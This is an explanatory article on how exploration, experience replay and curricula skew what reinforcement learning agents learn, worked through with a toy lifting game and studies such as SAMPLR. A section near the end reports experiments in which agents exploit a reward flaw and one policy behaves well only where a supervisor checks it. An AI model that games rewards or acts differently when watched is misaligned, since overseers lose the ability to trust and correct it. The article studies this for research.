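# How exploration and experience replay skew what a reinforcement learning agent learns about its partners and environment

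## How a learning agent gets its training data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program, called an agent, tries to find the behaviour that brings the largest total reward over time. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program studies examples that come with the right answers. A reward scores the action the agent took. As *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) points out, it does not show which action the agent should have taken, so the agent has to find that out by acting.

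*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes agents that learn from a fixed set of records from agents that gather experience freely. An agent that gathers experience produces much of its own training data. If it never tries an action, it collects no data on that action, and if it avoids certain people or places, it learns little about them. Developers also add random actions, give extra rewards for novelty and reuse old data, mostly to make training faster or more stable. The agent's behavior and these techniques both affect which experiences it learns from, and those experiences can differ from what it encounters in use.

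### States, policies and visits

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the current situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and it may involve chance. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

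Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the model with a Mars rover that must bring samples back to its base. The rover can drive down a steep slope, which gets it home half the time (a reward of 10) and destroys it half the time (−10). It can also take a longer route past two sites. On each of the first two legs of that route, the rover loses a point and may get stuck for good (−3).

The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, driving down the slope has a value of 0 because gains and losses cancel. The long route has a value of 4.1, so the best policy takes it.

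A policy also determines where the agent spends its time. Its *visitation distribution* records how often the agent is in each state while it follows the policy. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the discounted form:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, the sum runs over all steps from 0 onward, and the factor (1 − γ) turns the discounted counts into proportions. Without discounting, we would simply count the agent's decisions in each state. In 100 trips by the long route, the rover makes on average 100 decisions at the start, 90 at the first site and 72 at the second, because a tenth of the trips end on the first leg and a fifth of the rest end on the second. In 100 trips down the slope, it makes 100 decisions at the start and none at either site. After a thousand trips down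 the slope, it would have excellent data on the slope but none on the better route.

### Learning values from experience

The agent does not usually know the probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate values from what happens. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in 1992, is the method that most of the later examples build on. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action: the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it revises one entry:

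Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this update r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is a fresh estimate of what the action was worth. The bracket is the gap between the fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Estimates for actions that the agent did not take stay where they were. (When a neural network replaces the table of estimates, an update for one state can shift the estimates for others, for better or worse.)

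Tabular Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No real training run meets the first condition, so in practice it matters which states and actions a run neglects.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, so it can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. The policy that collected the data is the *behaviour policy*. It may be an older version of the agent, a version that takes more risks, or a different system whose logs someone kept. *On-policy* methods learn the value of the current policy from data that it collects. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), pairs Q-learning with an on-policy counterpart called Sarsa. Sarsa replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action that the agent takes next, even if that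 action is random. *On-Policy Learning*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that an on-policy learner can therefore account for the harm that exploration does. If an agent sometimes moves at random, Sarsa gives a lower value to a path along a cliff edge, while Q-learning values the path as though the agent will never move at random.

Off-policy learning lets an agent learn from a wider range of data, but that data doesn't include the results of actions the behaviour policy never took. Murphy gives this as one reason learning from a fixed dataset is harder than learning by interaction.

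### A partner is part of the environment

Many agents act among others. A *partner* is any other agent, human or artificial, whose actions affect the learner's results, whether it helps or competes. Suppose that the next state depends on the learner's action a and the partner's action b, with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). The learner controls only a. What it faces is an average over the things the partner might do:

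P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where μ(b | s) is the probability that the partner chooses b in state s. Expected rewards average in the same way. Albrecht and colleagues give the general version for any number of partners. The partner's habits enter the learner's world exactly as the steepness of the slope enters the rover's, and a learner that knows nothing of partners can still learn to deal with one.

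Albrecht and colleagues placed two agents on an 11 by 11 grid with two items to collect, one of which required both agents at once. In one version, each agent ran its own Q-learning and treated the other as part of the environment. In the other, a central learner chose both agents' actions. The separate learners improved faster because each had 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. The agents learned the best joint behaviour in both versions.

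If the partner is also learning, μ shifts during training and P shifts with it, even though the physical world stays the same. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can then fall into an endless cycle of adapting to one another. Data about a partner describe only how it behaved at a certain time and under certain conditions.

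### The lifting game

A very small game is enough to show these effects in numbers. In each round, the agent meets a partner next to a heavy load. The agent can try to lift the load, which succeeds only if the partner joins in, or work alone on something else. Its rewards are as follows.

| | Partner joins | Partner does not join |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lifts | 4 | 0 |
| Agent works alone | 3 | 3 |

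This is a version of the stag hunt from game theory. The agent gets a reward of 3 for working alone, whatever its partner would have done, and it collects data on partners only when it lifts.

If partners join with probability p, lifting earns 4p on average. Lifting is the better choice when 4p is greater than 3, that is, when partners join more than three quarters of the time.

In use, the finished agent meets two kinds of partner. Steady partners, 80% of the total, always join. Erratic partners, the other 20%, join half the time. Overall, partners join in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of rounds, so lifting earns 3.6 and the agent should lift. These proportions make up the game's *deployment distribution*, which is how often each situation and partner behaviour appears when people use the finished agent. The *training distribution* is how often each appears in the data the agent learns from.

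The agent meets a new partner each round and must act before its observations can show which of the two kinds the partner is. Such a fact is a *hidden parameter*, called an "aleatoric parameter" in the literature. Lifting earns 4 with a steady partner and only 2 with an erratic one. An agent that could see the difference would lift with steady partners, work alone beside erratic ones, and average 3.8. Without that knowledge, the agent does best by lifting with everyone.

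Each round is a separate episode, so there is no next state to value, and the Q-learning and Sarsa updates both reduce to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r − Q(a)]. If an agent correctly estimates the value of lifting at 3.6 and has a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate rises to 3.64 when the next partner joins and drops to 3.24 when the partner does not. With a learning rate of 1/k at the k-th lift, the estimate is the average of all the rewards of 4 and 0 so far, so it depends on which rounds go into that average.

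### Exploring and reusing experience

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may settle on a poor one because it has too little data on the others. The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration. The agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and picks at random from all the actions with probability ε. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the better-looking action 95% of the time, whatever the gap between the estimates. In *softmax* exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, the gap affects the choice because the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). A higher "temperature" τ makes the choice more random. In the lifting game, with correct estimates of 3.6 and 3, an ε-greedy agent lifts in 95% of rounds and a softmax agent with τ at 1 lifts in about 65%. Developers commonly reduce the randomness as training goes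 on. In the grid experiment, ε fell from 1 (fully random) to 0.05 over the first 80,000 steps. Albrecht and colleagues then measured performance with the random choices switched off, so the policy they scored differed from the one that gathered the data.

Random actions rarely take an agent far from familiar states, which is a problem when rewards are many correct moves away. A *curiosity bonus* is extra reward, given only in training, for novel, surprising or informative experience. In a simple version, the bonus is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in its current state. The agent learns to maximise the sum of the bonus and the ordinary reward, so it will travel to places where the bonus is high, whereas an ε-greedy agent experiments wherever it happens to be. The idea of artificial curiosity goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 that a learning system should receive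 reward where its own model of the world predicts badly.

A *replay buffer* stores the agent's past experience for training. After each step, the agent saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state. For each update, it draws a random batch from the buffer, and once the buffer is full, the oldest entries drop out. Murphy credits the technique to 1992 work by Long-Ji Lin. It became famous with the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with neural networks. In work published in 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used DQN to train agents to play Atari games from screen images. Replay lets the agent use each experience many times, and it breaks up long runs of similar experiences. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the problem with such runs by describing a spaceship that lands from the right several times in a row. Its network may then be so specialised that it fails to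 land from the left.

They also tested the parts of DQN separately, in a task with one agent and one item on a small grid. Results were noisy with replay alone and with only a target network, a copy of the estimates that stays fixed for a while to steady the updates. With both, the agent learned quickly and reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the two together as ways to stabilise training. The study's replay buffer held 10,000 steps and the agent drew a batch of 512 after every new step, so once the buffer was full, each experience was drawn about 512 times on average before it was discarded. Most of the data in any batch came from earlier versions of the agent, which is why replay requires an off-policy method. Old data do little harm if the environment stays the same, but they can mislead an agent whose partner has since changed.

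In the lifting game, each of these devices can make the training data differ from what the agent meets in deployment. While the agent and its partner are both still exploring, even a steady partner may sometimes fail to join. A bonus for surprise can draw the agent towards erratic partners. An agent that has given up lifting gets no further evidence about any partner. If the buffer holds a few bad rounds and the agent replays them often enough, they can outweigh many good ones. Each of these effects can move the share of joining partners in the data away from the true 90%, and the agent's choice changes if its estimate of that share falls below 75%.

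## When a skewed training distribution changes what is learned

Suppose 60% of the partners in the lifting game's training data are erratic, compared with 20% in deployment. A curiosity bonus could produce that many erratic partners. Partners in the data join in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of rounds, so lifting appears to earn 2.8, and the agent learns to work alone for 3. In deployment, lifting would have earned 3.6, so the agent loses 0.6 per round by working alone.

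Now suppose the agent can see which kind of partner it has. It keeps a separate estimate of what lifting earns with each kind (4 with steady partners, 2 with erratic ones), and those estimates are the same whether erratic partners make up 20% of the data or 60%. The same skew therefore doesn't lower its average reward in deployment, which is still 3.8, the most any agent could earn.

Even when the types are hidden, a small skew may do no harm. If a share e of the training partners is erratic, lifting appears to earn 4 − 2e, which is more than 3 when e is below 50%. At 45% the agent undervalues lifting (3.1 instead of 3.6) but still lifts.

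### Three kinds of mismatch

Let s be everything the agent can observe when it acts, a its action, and o what follows, including the partner's response. P(s) is how often situation s comes up, and P(o | s, a) is how often outcome o follows action a in situation s. Either distribution can differ between training and deployment.

If only P(s) differs, the agent sees the same situations in different proportions, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) defines this exactly as the case where two populations have the same distribution of outcomes given the observed variables, but different distributions of those variables. The lifting game with visible types is an example. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, explain that such a shift is harmless for an agent that keeps a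 separate value for each state in a table. A neural network's training objective, however, weights the error in each state by how often the state occurs, so a network too small to fit every state will be least accurate in the rare ones. A network that could store only one number for lifting would learn 2.8 even if the partner's type were among its inputs.

If P(o | s, a) differs between training and deployment, the same situation is followed by different responses. In the lifting game with hidden types, a partner standing by the load joins 70% of the time in training and 90% in deployment, even though no individual partner behaves differently. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), a study of how findings carry over from one population to another, models the same effect by attributing the change in responses to a shift in unobserved variables. Partners that are still exploring during training can also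 cause this mismatch, because their own behavior is different then.

Finally, P(s) may be zero in training for situations that occur in deployment, and some methods for choosing training data can cause this. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a sampler that favours states where rewards vary. Without smoothing, it gives no weight to states where rewards do not vary. An agent that always lifts gets exactly 4 from every steady partner, so an unsmoothed sampler of this kind would drop steady partners from its data.

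All three can be present when training ends, even if the world never changes afterwards. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) uses "distribution shift" for any difference between training and test conditions, but its experiments involve changes made after training, such as tampered game images and replaced teammates. An agent trained on perfectly representative data could still fail those tests.

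The agent that works alone in the lifting game is maximising the right reward, but with a wrong estimate of what lifting earns. This differs from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but not afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes reducing goal misgeneralisation by selecting training environments according to how far the agent falls short of the best possible return in them. Selecting environments this way can itself skew the training data.

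### Averaging over what the agent cannot see

A *curriculum* controls which environments an agent trains in, usually to keep them at a useful level of difficulty. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked out when this does harm. They call the resulting distribution mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift*.

Let θ stand for the parameters that vary between environments, and τ for the agent's history of observations and actions so far. The value of policy π in deployment is an average over the parameter values that the history leaves open:

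V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ)

The bar in P̄ marks the deployment distribution, and V(π | τ, θ) is the value if θ were known. By Bayes' rule, the weight P̄(θ | τ) is proportional to P̄(θ) · P(τ | θ), the product of how common θ is in deployment and how well θ explains the history τ. A curriculum replaces P̄(θ) with its own distribution P(θ) and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. In the lifting game, where the agent has no history with its partner, the curriculum lowers the average value of lifting from 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

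Jiang and colleagues count the shift as a problem only if it changes the best policy after some history. They show that it cannot do so if the history determines the value of θ and the two distributions have the same *support*, meaning that every value possible in deployment also occurs in training. The true value then gets all the probability, whatever its original probability was.

The whole loss disappears if the agent watches each partner once, in a round with somebody else, before it chooses. Steady partners always join, so a partner that fails to join must be erratic, and the agent works alone regardless of the share of erratic partners in training. If the partner joins, the chance that it is erratic is 11% with the deployment proportions and 43% with the training proportions. The skew lowers the agent's estimate of what lifting earns from 3.78 to 3.14, but both figures are above 3,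 so the agent lifts either way. If training had included no erratic partners, however, the agent would have no experience of what to do after a partner fails to join.

Parameters can stay hidden because the environment is random or because finding them out would take too many resources. This problem does not arise when the agent can observe what the curriculum varies, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of curricula that vary a goal the agent can see.

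### Prioritised level replay and the icy road

The curriculum they studied selects *levels*. A level specifies everything that can vary between environments, such as the walls of a maze. The simplest alternative is *domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. In his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) objects that this requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution, and that useful levels become harder to sample as the number of possible levels grows.

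*Prioritised level replay* keeps a store of the levels from which the agent seems to have most to learn. It ranks them by estimated *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the method uses the agent's prediction errors as a stand-in. In the robust version that Jiang and colleagues used, the agent trains on a stored level with probability p. Otherwise it plays a newly drawn level, which the method scores without training on it. (The agent collects fresh experience each time it returns to a level, whereas prioritised experience replay reuses stored transitions.) The chance of choosing stored level i is

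(1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_age(i)

P_score favours levels with high estimated regret, and P_age favours levels whose scores are old. P_score is proportional to h(Sᵢ)^(1/β), where Sᵢ is the level's score and h turns it into a priority. If h is one divided by the level's rank and β is 0.1, a setting from Jiang's thesis, the top-ranked level gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, so such a method can change the training distribution greatly.

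Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must cope with ice it cannot see. Ice is rare in deployment, but a curriculum may favour icy roads because the car can learn most from them. The car would then learn to expect ice and drive slowly in fair weather. One remedy, which they call *naive grounding*, is to make ice as common in training as it is in deployment and let the curriculum control everything else. The car then learns how common ice is, but gets little practice driving on it.

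Their own method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the car learns from them. At each step, it works out how likely each ice condition ahead would be in deployment, given the car's history on the chosen road, and samples one using those probabilities. It copies the car's physical state into a second simulator with the redrawn ice, applies the car's action there, and trains on the resulting reward and next state. Jiang and colleagues call this simulated step a *fictitious transition*. The car can then train in situations that would be rare in deployment, while the outcomes of its actions occur as often as they would in deployment.

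In the version of the lifting game where the agent watches its partner once, training with 60% erratic partners produces failures in 30% of rounds, compared with 10% in deployment, so the agent gets three times as much practice at responding to failures. When the watched partner joins, SAMPLR redraws the partner's type, making it erratic 11% of the time, so lifting earns the correct average of 3.78.

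To use the method, developers need a simulator they can reset to any state, and they must know how the hidden parameters are distributed in deployment. Weather records might give the distribution for ice, and the rules give it in games of chance. Developers could also estimate it from samples. Good estimates of the distribution may be much harder to find for human partners who have never met the agent.

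Jiang and colleagues prove that if both requirements hold and training reaches its equilibrium, the policy performs close to the best grounded policy on every level that can occur in deployment. Training directly on the deployment distribution guarantees only that average performance is close to the best, so an agent could do badly on rare levels without lowering its average much.

### Two tests of the correction

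In the first experiment, an agent had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct in each level, and the agent could not tell which. The apple was correct 70% of the time. A correct apple gave a reward of 3, and a correct banana gave 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple. The apple becomes the better choice when it is correct more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time.

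During 200 million training steps, domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0, because its agents struggled to get through the rooms. Prioritised level replay did worst. Its curriculum kept switching between apple levels and banana levels to raise regret, so the better choice kept changing. With naive grounding, the curriculum could still adjust the number of rooms but had to keep the apple correct 70% of the time. These agents solved more complex levels and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in this task, because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward. The benefit shrank when Jiang and colleagues made the apple correct 50% or 30% of the time. The further the true share is from 77%, the larger the skew needed to reverse the best choice.

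The second experiment used a racing game with invisible black ice, on which the car could neither brake nor accelerate. The share of icy tiles varied from track to track and averaged about 6%. As the car drove, SAMPLR updated its estimate of the share of icy tiles ahead. After 5 icy tiles and 15 clear ones, for example, the estimate would be 17%. Jiang and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps and then tested it on Formula 1 tracks not used in training. The scores increase with speed and distance covered, and the table shows their means and standard errors over ten runs.

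| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Prioritised level replay | Level replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

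On the deployment distribution, level replay scored 75 points higher with naive grounding than without it. The two versions differ only in whether the curriculum controls the ice. SAMPLR did no better than naive grounding on this distribution, but it did better on tracks with much more ice than usual, where the extra practice helped.

Agents trained with plain level replay saw less ice than those trained with domain randomisation, the opposite of the skew in the icy-road story. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clear tracks produced higher estimated regret because they allow higher returns. Developers may therefore need to measure which way a curriculum has moved the hidden parameters, since intuition can be wrong. SAMPLR was tested under ideal conditions, with a perfect model as the second simulator and exact ice probabilities, so the experiment does not show how well it works with learned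 approximations.

### The training distribution as a prior

The same averaging occurs without any deliberate curriculum in agents that learn to adapt. In *memory-based meta-learning*, developers train one network on many tasks, drawing a new task for each episode. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by storing its observations in memory. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows why the training distribution acts as such a network's *prior*, meaning its beliefs before it has any evidence.

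Their argument is simplest for prediction. Each episode starts with a task θ, drawn with probability P(θ), which then generates a sequence of observations τ. The network assigns the sequence a probability π(τ) and pays a penalty of −log π(τ). Nobody reveals θ to the network, so training minimises the average penalty over all tasks:

−Σ_τ P(τ) · log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

The minimum is at π(τ) = P(τ). A network that reaches it predicts each new observation exactly as a Bayesian would after starting from P(θ) and updating on everything seen so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on coins whose bias was equally likely to take any value. The ideal prediction for heads is then (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), which gives 4/5 after three heads in a row. The network's memory came to track the counts much as this formula requires. If the network had trained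 only on fair coins, the best prediction would have remained 1/2.

By a similar argument, a fully trained agent chooses actions that maximise its average reward over the training tasks. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both cases on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent chose repeatedly between two sources of random reward, all with known optimal solutions. After training, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum for the prior used in training, and separate runs converged on it in similar ways. The researchers did not test the networks under a different prior, but an agent that is optimal for one prior will choose wrongly wherever another prior makes a different choice optimal.

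Mikulik and colleagues caution that the result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. More complex tasks may not meet those conditions. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) found that standard recurrent agents, which keep a single best guess about the task, were overconfident. A real agent may therefore hold on to its training assumptions more firmly than an ideal Bayesian would.

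*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still uses this account of training. It equates the prior with the training distribution, limits its predictions to environments within that distribution's support, and treats any mismatch between training and deployment as a separate source of bias. It adds that the policy that collects the training sequences also affects what the predictor learns, so a representative set of tasks is not enough if that policy leaves parts of them unexplored.

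### Whether more data and larger networks solve the problem

Some of these errors disappear with enough data and a large enough network. A larger network can keep separate values for steady and erratic partners where a very small one would merge them. It may also detect clues that a smaller network misses, such as how a partner approaches the load, so that the partner's type is no longer hidden.

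But more data of the same kind will not correct the proportions. After 10,000 lifts with the skewed mix of partners, the agent would estimate that lifting earns about 2.80, with a standard error of 0.02. That estimate would be precise but 0.8 too low. Even with unlimited data of this kind and a perfect network, the estimate would be exactly 2.8.

More evidence about the individual partner does help. Ortega and colleagues cite a bound for an ideal Bayesian predictor: after t observations, its average extra penalty compared with a predictor that knows the true task θ* is at most

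(1/t) · log(1/P(θ*))

For a steady partner, the total extra penalty (in natural logarithms) is at most 0.22 with the deployment share of 80% and 0.92 with the training share of 40%. Neither total grows with t, so the average extra penalty from the skewed prior shrinks over a long relationship. If P(θ*) is zero, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the agent keeps observing its partner. An agent that works alone in the lifting game gets no observations, so the influence of its prior never fades.

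*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) covers the case where the prior is estimated from limited data. Its algorithm widens the estimated prior, which makes the agent less certain and so more responsive to new evidence. In simulations of a recommendation system, the algorithm's results stayed close to those of an agent that knew the true prior. Widening helps if the agent will see more evidence before it makes an important decision, but in a single round with a stranger, the agent still has to rely on the prior's average.

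### Grounding today's curricula

Many recent curricula favour tasks of intermediate difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by "learnability", which is highest where the agent succeeds only some of the time. *GenEnv* (2025), which trains language-model agents, rewards its environment simulator for producing tasks the agent solves about half the time. If success meant a completed lift, both rules would favour erratic partners, who join in exactly half of rounds.

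That isn't necessarily harmful. A language model can usually read the task it has been given, so a change in the mix of tasks is more like the lifting game with visible types. The danger is greater for things the task description leaves out, such as how reliable a simulated user or colleague is. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also points out that adaptive curricula add their own shift to the one the agent's changing policy already causes, so the target for the agent's value estimates moves for two reasons.

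The most direct correction is to mix real cases into training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Grounded Curriculum Learning* that robot curricula widen the gap between simulated and real tasks because they vary tasks without regard to those robots will face. In *GACL*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a "teacher" to generate tasks from a model of known real ones, and inserted a known real task with probability ε at each step. Success rates were 6.8% higher than with the best earlier methods for wheeled navigation and 6.1% higher for a four-legged robot. Both tests were in simulation, with a target distribution that the teacher knew only from samples.

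Mixing rounds from the deployment distribution into a skewed curriculum reduces the skew but does not remove it. If a curriculum for the lifting game offered 60% erratic partners, the agent would choose to lift only if more than 25% of the rounds came from the deployment distribution. If the curriculum offered only erratic partners, more than 62.5% of the rounds would have to come from that distribution.

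Reweighting can remove the skew entirely. An *importance weight* is an event's probability under the wanted distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. In the lifting game, each steady partner would count 0.8/0.4 = 2 times and each erratic partner 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 times, which brings the average for lifting back to 3.6. This requires that every type appear in the data and that the developers know each partner's type during training, even though the agent does not. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), a curriculum for language models learns which problems to choose by using estimates of how much each one contributes to improvement, and importance weights keep those estimates unbiased.

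*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses a causal diagram to find training tasks whose best decisions carry over to the target task. Agents trained with ordinary curriculum generators failed to learn a box-pushing puzzle and a maze with a button. Agents trained with causal versions of those generators learned both tasks and outperformed agents trained directly on the target.

Developers who don't know the deployment distribution can train for the worst one. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) treat the distribution of training partners as a prior and note that training on a fixed prior guarantees the best result only for that prior. Their method adjusts the mix of partners during training to be as unfavourable as possible to the current policy. The method produced more robust agents than self-play or training on an even mix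 of partners in coordination tasks that included a cooking game.

What the agent learns depends heavily on how an "unfavourable" mix of partners is defined. In the lifting game with hidden types, the mix that minimises the agent's reward consists entirely of erratic partners. The agent responds by working alone, which guarantees 3 but lowers its deployment reward by 0.6, as the accidental skew did. Villin and colleagues also consider a version based on regret, here the shortfall compared with an agent that knows its partner's type. To minimise its maximum regret, the agent should lift in half of all rounds, chosen at random. Its average shortfall is then at most 0.5 with either type, and it earns 3.3 in deployment.

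## Random exploration by the agent and by its partner

Random exploration can distort the data even when the mix of partners is right, because the agent or its partner behaves differently in training than it would in deployment. An agent that makes random moves has accidents that the finished agent will not have, and a partner that makes random moves looks less reliable than it is.

### Walking beside a cliff

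Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the effect of an agent's own random moves with a walk across a grid. The grid is 12 columns wide, with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and a cliff on the ten squares between them. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Sutton and Barto trained Q-learning and Sarsa on this task with ε-greedy exploration (ε = 0.1). Q-learning learned the shortest route, right along the edge, while Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning scored worse during training because its random moves sometimes took it over the edge.

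The agent has four possible moves, so on each edge square it steps off by accident with probability 0.1/4 = 2.5%. That costs 2.5 per square on average, or 25 over the ten squares. Walking one row higher adds only two steps. For any ε the comparison is roughly 10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε against 2, so the detour pays once ε is above about 0.8%. (This ignores the small risk of slipping twice from the higher row.)

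Both methods learn that stepping off the edge is very bad. But only Sarsa's estimates account for later random moves, so Sarsa learns the policy that suits an agent that will keep making them, while Q-learning learns the policy that suits an agent that will stop. If the developers turn off the random moves before deployment, Q-learning's route along the edge is better, because it takes 13 steps and a route along the top row takes 17. If they leave the random moves on, the Q-learning agent will keep falling off the edge.

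### When something else changes the action

An agent may carry out an action that its policy did not prefer because it is exploring or because a supervisor overrides it. Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what agents learn in such cases in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In one of their examples, a supervisor keeps an autonomous car on the road in training but will be absent in deployment, so the car should not learn to rely on the interventions. They add to the Markov decision process the probability P_A(a | π, s) that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π.

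Q-learning provably ignores modifications to the agent's actions. It converges to the best policy for an environment without them, provided the agent actually carries out every action in every state infinitely often. (If a supervisor always blocks an action, Q-learning gets no data on it, however much the agent's policy explores.) Sarsa's behavior depends on how it updates. If its update uses the next action that was carried out, Sarsa takes account of later modifications but not of one to the current action. If the update instead draws a fresh action from the policy, Sarsa ignores all modifications. Both versions are on-policy, so the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning does not explain the results, contrary to what earlier researchers had suggested. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that score best, take every modification into account.

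Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chose between a real task and a simulated one, but got the other task 10% of the time. In either task, it could do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work gave a reward of 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw gave 3 and 1. A supervisor checked how the policy would behave in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. For each method, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. Given these rewards, those policies have the following average returns with and without the supervisor.

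| Method | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with a fresh action | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sarsa with the action carried out | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategies | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Q-learning chose the real task, exploited the flaw everywhere and was caught each time. This policy is poor under supervision, although it would be the best one if there were no supervision. Sarsa, when trained on the action carried out, stayed in the simulation to avoid being caught. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's low-scoring policy may be preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

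Ignoring modifications to an agent's actions is a mistake if they will continue after training. In another of their tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. An agent trained with Q-learning drank the whisky. Developers can avoid this by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out. The randomness then counts as part of the environment, and the agent learns not to drink. The same method applies to a robot whose wheels slip beside a real cliff.

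### A partner that acts at random

Q-learning assumes good behaviour only in the agent's own later actions. A partner's random move is part of the outcome of the agent's action, so Q-learning and Sarsa both average over it.

Suppose partners in the lifting game act at random in a share x of training rounds and join in half of those rounds. Overall, they then join in (1 − x) × 90% + x × 50% of rounds. If x is 40%, they join in 74%, so lifting appears to earn 2.96 and the agent learns to work alone for 3. In deployment, where partners no longer explore, lifting would earn 3.6. The agent learns to work alone whenever x is above 37.5%.

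Seeing the partner's type fully protected the agent against a skewed mix of partners, but here it only raises the amount of randomness the agent can tolerate before it stops lifting. At 40% randomness, a steady partner joins 80% of the time, so lifting with it appears to earn 3.2 and the agent still lifts. Above 50%, the agent works alone even beside partners that will always join after training. Reweighting the partner types can't fix this, because every type behaves differently during training than it does afterwards.

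If developers control the partner, they can record which of its moves were random and leave those rounds out. In the remaining rounds of the lifting game, partners join 90% of the time, as they should. Removing the effect of random moves is harder in longer games, where a random move also changes later states. Agents that learn independently usually have no record of which of their partners' moves were random.

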